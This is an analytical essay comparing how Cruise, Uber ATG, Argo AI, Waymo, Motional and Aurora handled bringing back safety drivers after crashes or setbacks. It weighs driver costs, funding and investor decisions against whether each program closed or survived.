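GM blamed time, money and competition in its announcement. Barra added on a call with analysts that robotaxis were not GM's core business, according to RetailWire's *General Motors Abandons Cruise Robotaxi Plans* (2024). That was already true when GM bought Cruise in 2016 and when Barra was hoping for $50 billion in new revenue, so it cannot explain why GM left in December 2024.

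The argument about capital is stronger. If each of Cruise's 950 cars had covered as many miles as a Waymo car did in early 2026, with the same share of paid miles as Waymo's recent California figures, the fleet would have brought in about $103 million a year at $3 a mile. To collect the $1 billion Barra had hoped for, Cruise would have needed around 9,200 cars, or 4,600 if it could charge $6. GM would have had to pay for those cars, and for their depots and staff, on top of an engineering budget that already exceeded the fares Barra hoped for. S&P Global's *General Motors plans to no longer fund Cruise's robo-taxi development* quotes Paul Jacobson, GM's chief financial officer, saying that the business would need much more time and capital beyond the $10 billion GM had already invested.

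GM was also right about the competition. Waymo was expanding into more cities, and Tesla planned to start a robotaxi service in 2026. *With General Motors pulling the plug on Cruise* (Mathews, 2024) described Tesla as the only American carmaker left in the race. But Waymo had pulled further ahead partly because Cruise had spent more than a year without a paying service. The crash and the delay had therefore strengthened GM's two main reasons for ending the program.

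GM looked for investors to share Cruise's costs before giving up on the robotaxi program. Barra said in the fall that GM was considering outside investment, and Cruise planned to raise money by the first quarter of 2025. Jacobson told analysts in December that GM had talked to potential investors over the past year but that none of the options served its shareholders' interests. Transport Topics reported that some investors were interested, but GM's management still did not want to spend what the business would need.

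GM had taken on an unusually large share of Cruise's financial risk. In March 2022, it paid $2.1 billion for the Cruise shares held by SoftBank's Vision Fund, a large technology investor, and put in another $1.35 billion in SoftBank's place. By late 2024, GM owned about 90% of Cruise and was paying nearly all of its costs. A new investor would have had to value a company with no paid service and no firm date for one. That December, GM bought preferred shares from other holders, in two of the classes it had bought from SoftBank, for an amount it called insignificant. GM's withdrawal had by then destroyed most of the shares' value, so the price is poor evidence of what an investor might have paid that summer.

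### Whether the crash had already ended the program

By another account, Cruise was finished long before December 2024. IoT World Today attributed GM's decision to the bad headlines and fines that followed Cruise's handling of the crash, which had exhausted GM's patience. On this view, the program already had no future when the safety drivers returned, and GM would have closed it whatever they cost.

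The crash did most of the visible damage. Within weeks, Cruise lost its California permits, its founder and its paying customers, and GM soon cut much of its budget. The misleading reports slowed its recovery because Cruise had to convince regulators that both its cars and its statements about them could be trusted. Under its settlement with NHTSA, it had to report every 90 days on where and how its cars were driving, which traffic laws they had broken, and which safety results would require it to scale back. GM agreed to send representatives to quarterly meetings with the agency.

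But GM does not seem to have decided to close Cruise right after the crash. Eight months later, it lent Cruise $850 million and hired Marc Whitten, a former Amazon executive, to run it. Closing the program in November 2023 would have saved GM about $2 billion. Fines are also unlikely to explain the closure, since they came to about $2 million. Cruise had settled with the Public Utilities Commission in July, NHTSA in September and the Justice Department in November, so GM ended the program just as the investigations were ending. That timing fits a late decision, but GM may also have decided earlier and waited for the investigations to end.

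Cruise lost $791 million in the last quarter before the crash, which suggests that the crash alone does not explain the program's end. Even with driverless cars and no scandal, GM might not have tolerated that rate of spending for long. It had accepted the losses because it expected Cruise to grow quickly. After October 2023, Cruise lost less money but could no longer say when that growth would come. Its safety drivers were a sign of this problem. Their wages had almost no effect on GM's decision to end the program, but the months Cruise needed before it could remove them were expensive.

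Philip Koopman, a Carnegie Mellon University engineer who specializes in the safety of self-driving cars, has argued that one bad crash can put a developer out of business. Cruise is a good example, though its failure took 14 months and had other causes too. Its reports about the crash were misleading, its parent company was already paying nearly all its bills, and a competitor kept operating.

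## Uber ATG and Argo AI: closures before the driver was ever fully removed

Uber ATG lasted almost 33 months after one of its cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Cruise lasted less than half as long after its San Francisco crash, which the pedestrian survived. Argo AI closed five months after it began running cars with nobody in the driver's seat. Neither Uber ATG nor Argo had revenue from driverless service, so their histories show what drivers cost a program that has always depended on them.

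### From two people in each car to one

Until the fall of 2017, Uber ATG tested its cars with two people aboard. One sat in the driver's seat, ready to take over. The other, whom Uber called an event tagger, sat in the front passenger seat with a laptop, followed the car's path and noted anything unusual. In September and October 2017, Uber gave both jobs to the person in the driver's seat.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, examined this change after the crash in Tempe the following March. According to its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), Uber said that a new tablet had made tagging simple enough for one person to do while supervising the car, and that having one person per car let the company run more test cars.

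Uber's staffing in Tempe fits the second reason. At the time of the crash, it had 254 safety drivers there for 40 cars. If they worked full time, they could have filled two seats in every car for 16 hours a day, with about 30 people left over. Uber had apparently not used the change to cut staff, and it probably wanted the extra people for cars it had not yet added.

At the $35 an hour and 12 miles per hour used earlier, one person costs $2.92 per test mile and two cost $5.83. ATG's test miles brought in no revenue to offset this. It gave free rides during earlier testing, then stopped carrying passengers in November 2017 to concentrate on development.

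The NTSB found that removing the second operator from the car had made testing riskier. The driver then had more to do and sometimes had to look away from the road to use the tablet. Nobody else was in the car to spot a hazard or notice that the driver had stopped watching. The NTSB also cited research showing that people are poor at monitoring automated systems for rare failures, and get worse at it as the systems become more reliable. ATG's drivers would therefore have needed more help staying alert as the software improved.

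Uber had cameras pointed at its drivers, but supervisors told the NTSB that they rarely reviewed the recordings. Even so, between April 2017 and February 2018 Uber caught 18 drivers breaking its phone rules, retrained nine of them and fired the other nine. Uber was therefore catching drivers using their phones at the wheel during the same months in which it removed the second person from the car.

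### The crash and the return to two

On the night of March 18, 2018, one of the Tempe cars killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The car detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but never identified her as a pedestrian. Uber had programmed the system to wait a second before braking hard, partly to avoid reacting to false alarms, and had switched off Volvo's emergency braking during automated driving. The safety driver was streaming a television show on her phone and looked up about a second before the car hit Herzberg.

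The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react. It named the driver's distraction as the probable cause and listed ATG's weak oversight of its drivers among the contributing factors. It found that Uber had given up a safeguard by removing the second person, but did not find that a second person would have prevented the crash.

A second person in all 40 Tempe cars for 16 hours a day would have been a cheap safeguard, at about $8.2 million a year, or $3.4 million for the five months before the crash. Uber stopped automated testing on public roads the day after the crash and did not resume for 276 days. At its average rate of loss for 2018, ATG lost about $400 million in that time. Uber would have spent much of this money anyway, but it got no automated miles on public roads in return.

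Uber at first kept its Pittsburgh and San Francisco drivers on paid leave, StateScoop reported. In May, it permanently ended its Arizona testing, according to Fortune's *Uber Plans to Resume Testing Self-Driving Cars in Pittsburgh After Deadly Crash* (2018). In July, it dismissed about 100 drivers, most of them in Pittsburgh. CBS News reported that Uber was creating 55 positions for what it called mission specialists, who would train to work on both roads and test tracks.

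Uber therefore brought back the second person with a much smaller workforce. At $35 an hour, 55 full-time specialists would cost about $4 million a year, compared with about $26 million for the earlier 254 drivers in Tempe and 100 elsewhere.

ATG resumed automated driving in Pittsburgh on December 20, 2018, under a one-year approval from Pennsylvania. Route Fifty (2018) reported that the state required one person in the car below 25 miles per hour and two at 25 or above. Uber promised two in every car. Uber planned to start with a few cars near its offices and to drive only on weekdays, in daylight and in good weather, according to the Associated Press' *Uber resumes autonomous vehicle tests in Pittsburgh* (2018).

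According to the NTSB, Uber also lowered its top testing speed from 45 miles per hour to 25 and limited each specialist to four hours in the driver's seat per shift, down from ten. A new camera system sounded a chime and sent a report to a supervisor when the person at the wheel looked away for several seconds. The NTSB judged that the second person and the live monitoring began to address the oversight failures that had contributed to the crash.

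Uber had also improved the software. When it simulated the Tempe crash with a version from September 2018, the car recognized Herzberg 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. Yet in November 2019, eleven months after its return, ATG was still testing on a one-mile loop near its Pittsburgh headquarters.

The one-mile loop was a limit that Uber had set for itself, and a shortage of staff doesn't explain it. With two people in each car, the 55 specialists could have run about 27 cars on a single weekday shift. Some of them probably worked on test tracks, or in the human-driven cars that Uber planned to use in Toronto and San Francisco, but a one-mile loop needs far fewer than 27 cars. Removing the second person from each car would not have lifted the limit.

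### What ATG spent

Uber's filings give two measures of ATG's cost, and both include other projects such as flying cars. Its IPO filing gives research and development spending (Carrier Management, 2019). Its annual report for 2019 gives the unit's adjusted loss, which covers more kinds of expense but excludes share awards and depreciation.

| Year | Research and development | Adjusted loss |
|---|---|---|
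| 2016 | $230 million | – |
| 2017 | $384 million | $543 million |
| 2018 | $457 million | $537 million |
| 2019 | – | $499 million |

ATG's loss was smaller in 2019 because Toyota paid Uber $42 million that year for joint development work. Without this income, the loss would have been $541 million, slightly more than the year before, so the smaller loss is not evidence that Uber had cut ATG's spending.

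Before the crash, pay for those 354 drivers would have been about 5% of ATG's annual loss. In 2019, pay for the 55 specialists would have been less than 1% of the loss, and half of that would have gone to the second person in each car. Axios' *Uber committed to self-driving cars, despite setbacks* (2019) reported that ATG had built more than 250 self-driving vehicles. If Uber had run 250 of them for 16 hours a day, far more driving than ATG ever did after the crash, the second person would have cost $51 million a year, or about a tenth of the 2019 loss.

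ATG had hundreds of millions of dollars a year, but Cruise was better funded. Carrier Management reported that Cruise had spent $728 million in 2018 and expected to spend more than $1 billion in 2019.

The return of the second person did not deter investors either. In 2019, Toyota and the parts maker Denso together invested $667 million in ATG, and SoftBank's Vision Fund invested $333 million. The deal valued ATG at $7.25 billion including the new money, according to Debevoise (2020), a law firm that represented Toyota. These investors knew about the crash and the tighter limits on testing, yet they provided $1 billion, enough to cover two years of losses at the 2019 rate, which suggests that partial reinstatement was not the problem.

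### The sale to Aurora

On December 7, 2020, Uber agreed to transfer ATG to the self-driving startup Aurora. According to Uber's *Form 8-K* (2020), Uber would invest $400 million in cash in Aurora and own about 26% of the company. Together, Uber, ATG's other investors, and the employees who moved to Aurora would own about 40%. The two companies also planned an agreement to launch self-driving vehicles on Uber's ride-hailing network.

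*Uber sells self-driving vehicle unit to Aurora* (Chapman and Hull, 2020) reported that the deal valued Aurora at $10 billion and that Aurora planned to launch trucks before passenger cars. Tech Brew's *Uber Offloads Self-Driving and Flying Taxi Units* (2020) put ATG's value at about $4 billion, which is 40% of Aurora's valuation and 45% less than ATG was worth in 2019. But Uber was contributing $400 million in cash as well as ATG in exchange for its share, so ATG itself may have been worth closer to $3.6 billion, about half its 2019 valuation.

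Uber paid another company $400 million to take ATG. That was slightly less than ATG had lost in ten months of 2019, and Uber would no longer have to cover ATG's losses.

The sale to Aurora closed in January 2021, ending Uber's own program. ATG's work continued, because Aurora was taking on its staff of about 1,200, according to Smart Cities Dive (2020).

### Why Uber sold

Associated Press (2020) linked the sale to the coronavirus pandemic, which had badly damaged Uber's main business. Uber reported that its revenue from rides in the second quarter of 2020 had fallen 67% from a year earlier, from $2.4 billion to $790 million. It was cutting more than $1 billion from its annual costs and aimed to become profitable, on its own adjusted measure, in 2021. The self-driving unit was an obvious candidate for sale because it lost hundreds of millions of dollars a year and had no customers.

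But even before the pandemic, Uber was under pressure to make a profit. In February 2020, Uber (2020) reported that ATG's quarterly loss had grown from $105 million to $130 million in a year. Uber's chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, said in the same results that "the era of growth at all costs is over."

Fortune's *Uber still isn’t a business built to last* (2020) called the unit that housed Uber's self-driving business, ATG, the company's second-biggest money loser, after food delivery. Dropping ATG would have reduced Uber's $615 million adjusted loss that quarter by about a fifth. This was less than the article suggested when it said that eliminating the unit would bring the company close to making money, but it was still a large saving, and passengers would not have noticed the closure.

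Uber had $11.3 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of 2019, enough to cover ATG's losses for many years. The pandemic probably affected the timing of the sale more than the decision to sell. Uber reported that ATG lost $72 million in the last quarter of 2020, 45% less than a year earlier. Like Cruise's parent company, Uber gave up on its program when it was costing less than before.

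ATG's slow technical progress made that decision easier. Uber's co-founder Travis Kalanick had once called self-driving cars "existential" for the company. By April 2019, Axios reported, Uber was telling prospective shareholders to expect a long period of "hybrid autonomy," in which it would still rely on human drivers. Seven months later, its test cars were still on the one-mile loop.

The crash contributed to this delay. It stopped automated testing on public roads for nine months, and Uber's precautions afterward left little variety in ATG's driving. ATG might have had more to show Uber's board in 2020 if it had spent those two years testing at 45 miles per hour, by day and night. The second staff member's pay, perhaps $2 million a year, was barely a factor in the sale.

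### Argo's driverless tests

Argo AI is even weaker evidence that returning drivers end programs. In May 2022, it was removing drivers from test cars in Miami and Austin, after several years of testing in both cities with safety drivers at the wheel. Employees ordered rides in the driverless cars through a test app. According to Claims Journal's *Argo Testing Driverless Vehicles on Miami and Austin Streets* (2022), Argo's announcement gave no date for commercial use.

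Argo's work for other companies still needed safety drivers. Claims Journal reported that the ride-hailing company Lyft and the retailer Walmart were running pilot programs with Argo's technology. Both Lyft's passenger rides and Walmart's deliveries had a safety driver aboard. Argo had therefore removed drivers only where it had no customers.

Argo's driverless employee rides saved very little money. They mattered because they might lead to a driverless service for paying passengers. Argo, Ford and Lyft had hoped to put at least 1,000 cars on Lyft's network over several years. Keeping safety drivers in 1,000 cars for 16 hours a day would have cost about $204 million a year in pay, so the plan made commercial sense only if Argo could eventually remove the drivers.

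Argo does not appear to have reinstated safety drivers in the cars it had begun running without them. Neither its own announcement nor the news coverage of its closure mentions its doing so. The driverless tests lasted little more than five months and carried no customers, so Argo could have put some drivers back without attracting attention. Unless evidence of that emerges, Argo counts against the claim, because its backers closed it soon after it first removed drivers.

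### Ford and Volkswagen stop paying

Ford committed $1 billion to Argo in 2017. After a 2020 deal, Ford and Volkswagen held equal stakes and together owned most of the company. Ford (2022) announced on its third-quarter earnings call that it would wind Argo down. Jim Farley, its chief executive, said he still believed in Level 4 autonomy, in which a car drives itself within set limits without a person ready to take over. But he expected "a very long road" and said the industry had invested more than $100 billion and that no one had defined a profitable business at scale.

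The Associated Press' *Ford disbands Argo AI autonomous vehicle unit, posts loss* (2022) reported that Ford executives saw no path to profit on fully autonomous vehicles. The executives did not blame safety drivers' wages or a return to supervised driving, though driver costs were still part of the problem. In tests, Argo had run some cars without a safety driver, but it had not shown when it could do so across a paid service.

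Ford's pessimism was reasonable in 2022. Pony.ai didn't break even in Guangzhou until three years later, and then only on the cost of running the cars, so a carmaker that wanted a return sooner had good reason to invest elsewhere.

Ford moved its spending to driver-assistance systems for the cars it sells. Some of these require the owner to watch the road constantly, while more advanced ones let the owner look away until the car alerts them to take over. Both keep the owner in the driver's seat, doing unpaid what Argo had to pay someone to do, so Ford could sell the technology without first solving the problem that had kept safety drivers in robotaxis.

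Ford also had other uses for its money. *Ford posts loss, takes sharp turn away from automated driving* (Lienert and White, 2022) connected the decision to the rising cost of switching to electric vehicles and contrasted Ford with GM, which was then increasing its investment in Cruise. GM gave up on robotaxis two years later.

Ford wrote down its investment in Argo by $2.7 billion before tax, which produced a net loss of $827 million for the quarter. The write-down was a non-cash charge that reflected Ford's lower estimate of its stake's value, so it can't be compared directly with a year of drivers' wages or engineers' salaries.

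Volkswagen's part in the closure is less clear. Farley said that Ford was working out the details with Volkswagen and Argo, but he gave only Ford's reasons. As an equal owner, Volkswagen could have tried to keep Argo going by taking over Ford's share of the costs or finding another partner, but it did neither. If the two had been sharing costs equally, Ford's withdrawal would have roughly doubled Volkswagen's bill, so even a partner with more faith in Argo might have left.

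### No date for driverless revenue

ATG had put a second person back in each car, while Argo had taken the driver out of some of its cars. ATG then attracted a billion dollars and later went to a buyer that kept its engineers at work, whereas Argo's owners wound it down within months of its first driverless tests. If the return of staff were what drove backers away, Argo should have fared better than ATG.

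Uber and Ford had both stopped expecting driverless revenue by any date they could plan around. At ATG's 2019 rate of loss, each further year would have cost about $500 million, roughly 125 times the yearly pay of its 55 mission specialists. A backer could afford safety drivers for years if it believed a large business would follow, but saving their wages made little difference once it no longer believed that.

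Uber's return to robotaxis fits this explanation, though its spending has also changed. *Uber Begins Driverless Robotaxi Tests In Bay Area* (Maxwell, 2026) reported in November that Uber, the carmaker Lucid and the self-driving company Nuro had started testing without safety drivers. Nuro supplies the driving system, so Uber no longer has to run a development program like ATG. Uber has invested $500 million in Lucid, about as much as ATG lost in 2019. The partners plan to open the service to the public in the first quarter of 2027.

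## Programs that stepped back and survived: Waymo, Motional and Aurora

Waymo, Motional and Aurora all retreated while developing driverless service, and all three were still in business in December 2026. Waymo moved staff back into the driver's seat in 2018. Motional stopped its paid rides in 2024. Aurora, which had taken over Uber ATG, put a person at the wheel of its self-driving trucks in May 2025, less than three weeks after it started hauling freight without one. Any explanation of why Cruise and ATG ended must also be consistent with the survival of these three companies.

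### Waymo changes seats

Waymo had given itself until the end of 2018 to open a public taxi service with fully automated cars. With weeks left, The Information's *Waymo’s Cars Play It Safer After Incidents and ‘Driver Fatigue’* (2018) reported that the company had put safety drivers back behind the wheel of its most advanced prototypes within the past month or so because of safety concerns. For about a year before, those employees had generally sat in the passenger seat or the back.

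FreightWaves reported that when the tests began in 2017, a Waymo employee sat in the back to monitor the car, leaving the driver's seat empty. Because an employee was usually already in the car, putting drivers back mostly meant moving that person to the driver's seat, which made it a partial and inexpensive reinstatement.

Waymo's other changes cost more. Engadget's *Waymo reportedly returns safety drivers to its autonomous cars* (2018) reports that the company added co-drivers to daytime shifts across its broader fleet, which already had them at night, and began installing cameras to catch drivers nodding off. In June, a safety driver in one of its minivans had apparently fallen asleep, accidentally switched off the driving software and crashed. Waymo was therefore paying partly to guard against its own safety drivers' failings, much as Uber did after Tempe. It also hired Deborah Hersman,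 a former head of the NTSB, as chief safety officer.

At the $35 an hour used for the other programs, a co-driver for eight daytime hours a day costs about $102,000 a year per car. If even 100 cars ran that way, Waymo spent about $10 million a year on co-drivers, more than Cruise probably spent on all of its returning safety drivers in 2024.

Waymo met its deadline with a reduced service. It opened its commercial service, Waymo One, in December 2018 to a few hundred people who had already been riding in its cars. In the launch announcement, Waymo said that trained drivers would supervise the cars "at first," and that it had already given some of its early riders fully driverless rides. John Krafcik, then its chief executive, had lowered expectations the month before when he said that a safety driver might be aboard and that the service might not be open to everyone in Phoenix.

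Waymo's initial period with safety drivers lasted nearly two years. Robitzki reported in *Waymo Ditches Human Safety Drivers in Its Self-Driving Taxis* that over 90% of the company's rides still had a person behind the wheel before the pandemic stopped the service in March 2020. When the service reopened that October, every ride was driverless. Waymo was keeping its operators out of the cars until it finished fitting barriers between the front and rear seats.

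Waymo planned to bring the operators back later that year, this time to expand its service. Driverless cars covered only about half of its 100-square-mile service area, and cars with operators could serve the rest and add capacity. Two years earlier, The Information had reported that Waymo was testing its most advanced cars in an area of about 60 square miles. The testing area and the driverless service area are slightly different measures, but Waymo seems to have spent those two years making its cars reliable in roughly the same amount of territory.

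Waymo's service became all-driverless about 23 months after its safety drivers returned. GM closed Cruise's robotaxi business 14 months after Cruise's crash. Waymo survived the longer wait, so a long wait alone is not enough to end a program.

### Who rescued Motional

Motional, whose paid rides had always carried safety drivers, stopped those rides in 2024. One of its backers pulled back, but another stayed, and the company survived.

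Hyundai and Aptiv, a car-parts maker, founded Motional in 2020, investing $2 billion each, according to KED Global's *Hyundai’s JV Motional delays robotaxi commercialization, cuts jobs* (2024). Motional lost money and delayed the commercial launch of its robotaxi from the end of 2023 to 2024. Aptiv then decided to cut its share of the common stock from 50% to 15%. It planned to sell 11% of the company to Hyundai and exchange up to 21% for preferred shares, which usually rank ahead of common stock for payouts.

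Hyundai agreed to spend $923 million, but only $475 million of that was new money for Motional. The other $448 million went to Aptiv for 11% of Motional. That price valued Motional at about $4 billion, roughly what its founders had put in. But Hyundai was an unusual buyer, because it would have lost most of its own investment if Motional had failed.

KED Global reported that Hyundai then owned 66.8% of Motional, while Quartz reported about 85%. Both figures could be right if Aptiv held about 21% of the company in preferred shares, because Hyundai's 66.8% of all the shares would then be about 85% of the common stock.

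On May 7, 2024, days after Hyundai rescued it, Motional (2024) announced that it would cut jobs, put less effort into "near-term commercial deployments" and concentrate on the core driving technology. Karl Iagnemma, its chief executive, wrote that driverless cars would reach the market when the technology was ready and "the business case for autonomous deployment is clear." Quartz reported that Motional would stop its Las Vegas rides with Uber and Lyft and postpone its commercial robotaxi service to 2026.

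### Why it didn't pay drivers and carry on

Motional could easily have afforded the drivers. By December 2026, its cars had driven a little over a million miles in Las Vegas, according to Dnistran in *Hyundai's Robotaxi Service Is Now Fully Driverless*. At 12 miles per hour, safety drivers for all those miles would have cost about $2.9 million, or 0.6% of the money Hyundai put in. Motional had completed more than 100,000 rides in the city by the time of the pause. At the $24 a ride estimated from Waymo's California trips, safety drivers for those rides would have cost about $2.4 million.

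Motional kept testing with safety drivers during the pause, and Quartz expected it to add new cities to Boston, Pittsburgh and Las Vegas. Without passengers, the company no longer had to keep cars on the road for set hours, handle pick-ups at casinos or support two ride-hailing apps, and its engineers could still work on the driving system. Iagnemma said the early deployments had "yielded valuable insights," which suggests that Motional thought it had learned most of what paid rides could teach it for the time being.

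Motional had no driverless revenue to protect. Each supervised ride probably cost more in driver pay than it brought in, so selling more rides meant larger losses, and the company had no date for removing the drivers.

The timing of Motional's return supports this reading. The company went 22 months without selling rides, then came back to Uber's app in March 2026 with operators aboard and removed them nine months later. It was willing to pay operators on a commercial service once it could expect to do without them fairly soon.

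Motional's driverless service, which opened on December 2, has only "a handful" of cars, Dnistran reported. They are available from noon to 10 p.m. around the Strip, downtown and other busy districts. Drivers for five cars on that schedule would cost about $640,000 a year, so removing them has saved Motional very little so far. The company aims to have hundreds of robotaxis in Las Vegas and Pittsburgh by the end of 2026, including cars for testing and development.

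Motional also lost its head start because of the pause. Its cars had begun carrying Uber passengers in Las Vegas in 2022, but Zoox started charging for driverless rides there in August 2026 and Waymo followed in September, according to TechSpot's *Robotaxi race heats up in Las Vegas as Hyundai and Uber enter* (2026). In *Hyundai Motor's Motional begins commercial service of robotaxi in Las Vegas* (Nam, 2026), Hyundai's executive chair, Chung Euisun, conceded that the group was behind Tesla and Chinese vehicles in self-driving. Chung blamed slow cooperation between hardware and software developers and expected to catch up in about two years, which was more time than GM had still been willing to give Cruise.

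It is unclear how much money Motional used while it waited. If the $475 million was its only funding from May 2024 to the driverless launch, it could have spent about $15 million a month, a twelfth of Cruise's monthly cash use in 2024. Hyundai may have put in more. Either way, the job cuts made Motional smaller, and a smaller program is easier to fund through a long delay.

### Aurora and the truck maker

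Aurora's trucks are a useful comparison because nobody had been hurt when the company stepped back. On May 1, 2025, Aurora announced that it had begun commercial service in Texas with two driverless trucks, both built by PACCAR, the parent company of Kenworth and Peterbilt.

Fifteen days later, Aurora's chief executive wrote in *Updating Our Driverless Operations* (Urmson, 2025) that PACCAR had asked for a person in the driver's seat because the trucks had certain prototype parts. Aurora insisted that its safety case didn't require one, but agreed. An observer had already been riding in the back on some trips, and Aurora moved that person to the front.

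PACCAR's doubts may have gone beyond the parts. Transport Topics' *Aurora Reverses Course, Puts Human Back in Driver’s Seat* noted that two days before Urmson's post, Bleecker Street Research had claimed that PACCAR hadn't yet given Aurora permission to run the trucks commercially without drivers and thought the technology needed more time. Bleecker Street was a short seller, so it stood to profit if Aurora's shares fell. PACCAR didn't comment at the time, but its later conduct fits the second part of the claim.

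Aurora and the trade press described the observer's job differently. Transport Topics wrote that the observer could intervene if needed, while Urmson wrote that the observer would not operate the truck. An Aurora spokesperson later told Lockridge that observers "could be in any seat" (*Aurora Rolls Out Next Generation of Driverless Trucks for Commercial Freight*, 2026). But the observers held commercial driver's licenses, according to Overdrive's *Aurora adds 1K-mile 'driverless' lane* (2026), so one sitting at the wheel could presumably take control.

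Aurora counted nearly 440,000 driverless miles by the end of June 2026, but it had driven only a little over 6,000 of them when it announced the change. Almost all of the rest therefore had someone in the driver's seat. The software may have done all the driving, but operating with nobody in the front, as Waymo does, is a harder test.

### What the observers cost

Trucks cover highway miles quickly, so an observer costs much less per mile than a safety driver in city traffic. If an observer with a commercial license costs $50 an hour and the truck averages 55 miles per hour, the observer costs 91 cents a mile, or about $400,000 for all 440,000 miles. Waiting time and nights away from home might double that. By comparison, Aurora lost $816 million in 2025, according to Transport Topics' *Aurora Expands Driverless Network for Runs to Phoenix* (2026).

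The observer would become expensive only in a larger fleet. 中财网's *Aurora二季巨亏2.7亿 自动驾驶卡车每英里定价曝光* (2026), a report from a Chinese financial site, said Aurora aimed to charge more than $2 a mile when it runs the truck itself, and more than 85 cents when a customer owns the truck and subscribes to the driving system. At those minimum prices, an observer costing 91 cents a mile would use up nearly half of the first and all of the second.

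Under the same assumptions, observers for 200 trucks would cost about $41 million a year if each truck drove 225,000 miles, the annual pace that Aurora's *First Quarter 2026 Shareholder Letter* (2026) reported for its busiest trucks. That is about half of the $80 million or so in annual revenue that the letter forecast from a fleet of that size. Aurora could tolerate the expense while it was small, but it couldn't build the business it had promised investors while still paying for observers.

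### How Aurora got the observer out

Aurora solved its problem with PACCAR by buying tractors made by International, a rival manufacturer, and hiring the engineering company Roush to fit them with its equipment. In the fall of 2025, it planned to drop the observers in the second quarter of 2026, according to Transport Topics' *Aurora Prepares for Pivotal Launches as Losses Continue in Q3* (2025). It missed that target by three weeks. Transport Topics' *Aurora unveils its second-generation autonomous trucks* (2026) reported that the new trucks launched on July 22 without anyone at the wheel, though a roadside assistance specialist may sit in the back on longer routes.

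PACCAR's position was unchanged six days after the launch, when its chief executive, Preston Feight, told analysts that the company had "no plans to take the driver out at this point in time." Transport Topics' *Paccar leaves drivers in autonomous trucks for now* (2026) reported one exception: PACCAR's Peterbilt trucks with another developer's system were already running with empty cabs on private roads in the oil fields of Texas and New Mexico.

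After the launch, Aurora had still not removed observers from all its trucks. In late July, only a handful of its 25 trucks were the new International models, according to Transport Topics' *Aurora advances third-generation hardware work* (2026). The others probably still had a person in front, given PACCAR's position. Aurora expected to have a couple of hundred trucks running by the end of the year.

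Aurora lost roughly $1 billion during the 14 months it had people back in its trucks. As with Cruise, most of that would have gone to engineers anyway. But Aurora could continue because it had nearly $1.2 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, according to 中财网. That would last 16 to 19 months at the $190 million to $220 million a quarter it expected to use on average in 2026. Cruise had only weeks of cash left when GM gave up on it.

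Aurora had also presumably sold more shares, since its operations used $225 million in the second quarter but its cash and investments fell by only about $100 million. Its revenue that quarter was $2 million. Investors were buying into a company with hardly any customers and bigger losses than ATG ever had because they expected its trucks to earn a great deal later.

### Staff who were already aboard

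Waymo and Aurora were already paying people to ride in many of their vehicles, so moving them to the driver's seat added little to their costs. Cruise had built up a large fleet with nobody inside, so reinstating safety drivers was much more expensive, and perhaps this is why it failed.

Reinstating drivers added far less in wages at Waymo and Aurora than it would have at Cruise. Waymo paid nothing extra when an employee moved into the driver's seat. Aurora had two trucks, and even if neither had carried an observer before, filling both driver's seats for 16 hours a day would have cost about $580,000 a year. For Cruise's 950 cars, the figure was $194 million.

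But Cruise never paid those wages, because it left nearly all of those cars parked. It gave up a paid driverless service in San Francisco. Waymo had no such service to lose in 2018, only a promise to launch one, which it partly kept by launching with drivers. Aurora kept hauling the same freight for the same customers, since freight can be hauled with or without someone in the cab. So Cruise's driverless cars do help explain why it had more to lose, though the lost service mattered more than the wages.

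Uber's ATG is an exception. Relative to the program's spending, adding a second person to its cars cost as little as Waymo's step back, but Uber still gave ATG away within two years of the cars' return to the road.

Unlike Cruise, Waymo and Aurora also had not lost a permit, so they could move employees to different seats and keep driving the next day. Cruise and ATG each went more than six months without automated driving on public roads. If a Waymo minivan had dragged a pedestrian in 2018, having an employee in the back seat would not have kept the program on the road.

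Waymo's cars now run without employees on board, so repeating its 2018 move by putting drivers back in them would cost hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Taking the last employee out of the car gives an operator the savings that justify the business, but it also makes reinstating safety drivers expensive.

### The cases side by side

TuSimple, a self-driving truck company based in San Diego, ran a truck on an Arizona highway with nobody aboard in December 2021. In April 2022, one of its trucks swerved into a highway barrier with a safety driver at the wheel, and in December 2023 the company announced that it would wind down its U.S. business. The order of events resembles Cruise's, but TuSimple's truck already had a safety driver when it crashed, and a fight over control did the company a lot of damage between the crash and the announcement.

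Many other trucking programs ended without that kind of attention. *The State of Autonomous Trucks in 2026* (Paxton, 2026) calls the industry of the early 2020s "a graveyard of failed startups and R&D projects." Most of those programs never got as far as removing their safety drivers.

The table omits TuSimple because its crash didn't lead it to reinstate safety drivers. Fleet sizes are from the time of the trigger unless the entry gives another date.

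| Program | Before | Trigger | Response | Fleet | Backer | Months to outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise | Paid driverless rides | Dragged a pedestrian, October 2023; misleading reports | Pause, then a few supervised cars | 950 cars | GM, about 90% owner | 14, closed |
| Uber ATG | One safety driver per car | Killed a pedestrian, March 2018 | Pause, then two people per car | 40 cars in Tempe | Uber; Toyota, Denso and SoftBank from 2019 | 33, sold to Aurora |
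| Argo AI | Driverless tests with employees, from May 2022 | No crash; owners saw no path to profit | No known reinstatement | Unknown | Ford and Volkswagen | 5 from first driverless tests, closed |
| Waymo | Employee aboard, usually not in the driver's seat | Safety concerns, fall 2018 | Employee moved to driver's seat; co-drivers by day | Unknown for its most advanced cars | Alphabet | 23, all rides driverless |
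| Motional | Safety driver on every paid ride | Aptiv cut its stake; no clear business case, 2024 | Paid rides stopped; jobs cut | Unknown; a handful of driverless cars in December 2026 | Hyundai | 31, paid driverless rides |
| Aurora | Driverless freight, observer in back on some trips | PACCAR's request, May 2025 | Observer moved to driver's seat | 2 trucks; 25 by July 2026 | Shareholders | 14, trucks without observers |

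### Drivers, crashes or backers

The programs that put staff back did not clearly do worse than the ones that didn't, which is evidence against the idea that returning drivers caused closures. Four of the six put someone in the driver's seat or added a second person. Two of those ended (Cruise and ATG) and two continued (Waymo and Aurora). Argo closed without putting anyone back. Driver pay was at most a small share of spending at each of the four. The time lost also doesn't distinguish well between the programs that ended and those that continued. Aurora's delay lasted as long as the period between Cruise's crash and its closure, and Waymo's lasted nine months longer.

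The survival of Waymo, Motional and Aurora rules out a simple link between reinstating safety drivers and closure. Reinstating them may still endanger a program that has already sold driverless rides, because only Cruise had sold such rides to passengers before bringing drivers back. Aurora is the closest comparison, but it had been selling driverless freight service for only about two weeks and had just two trucks.

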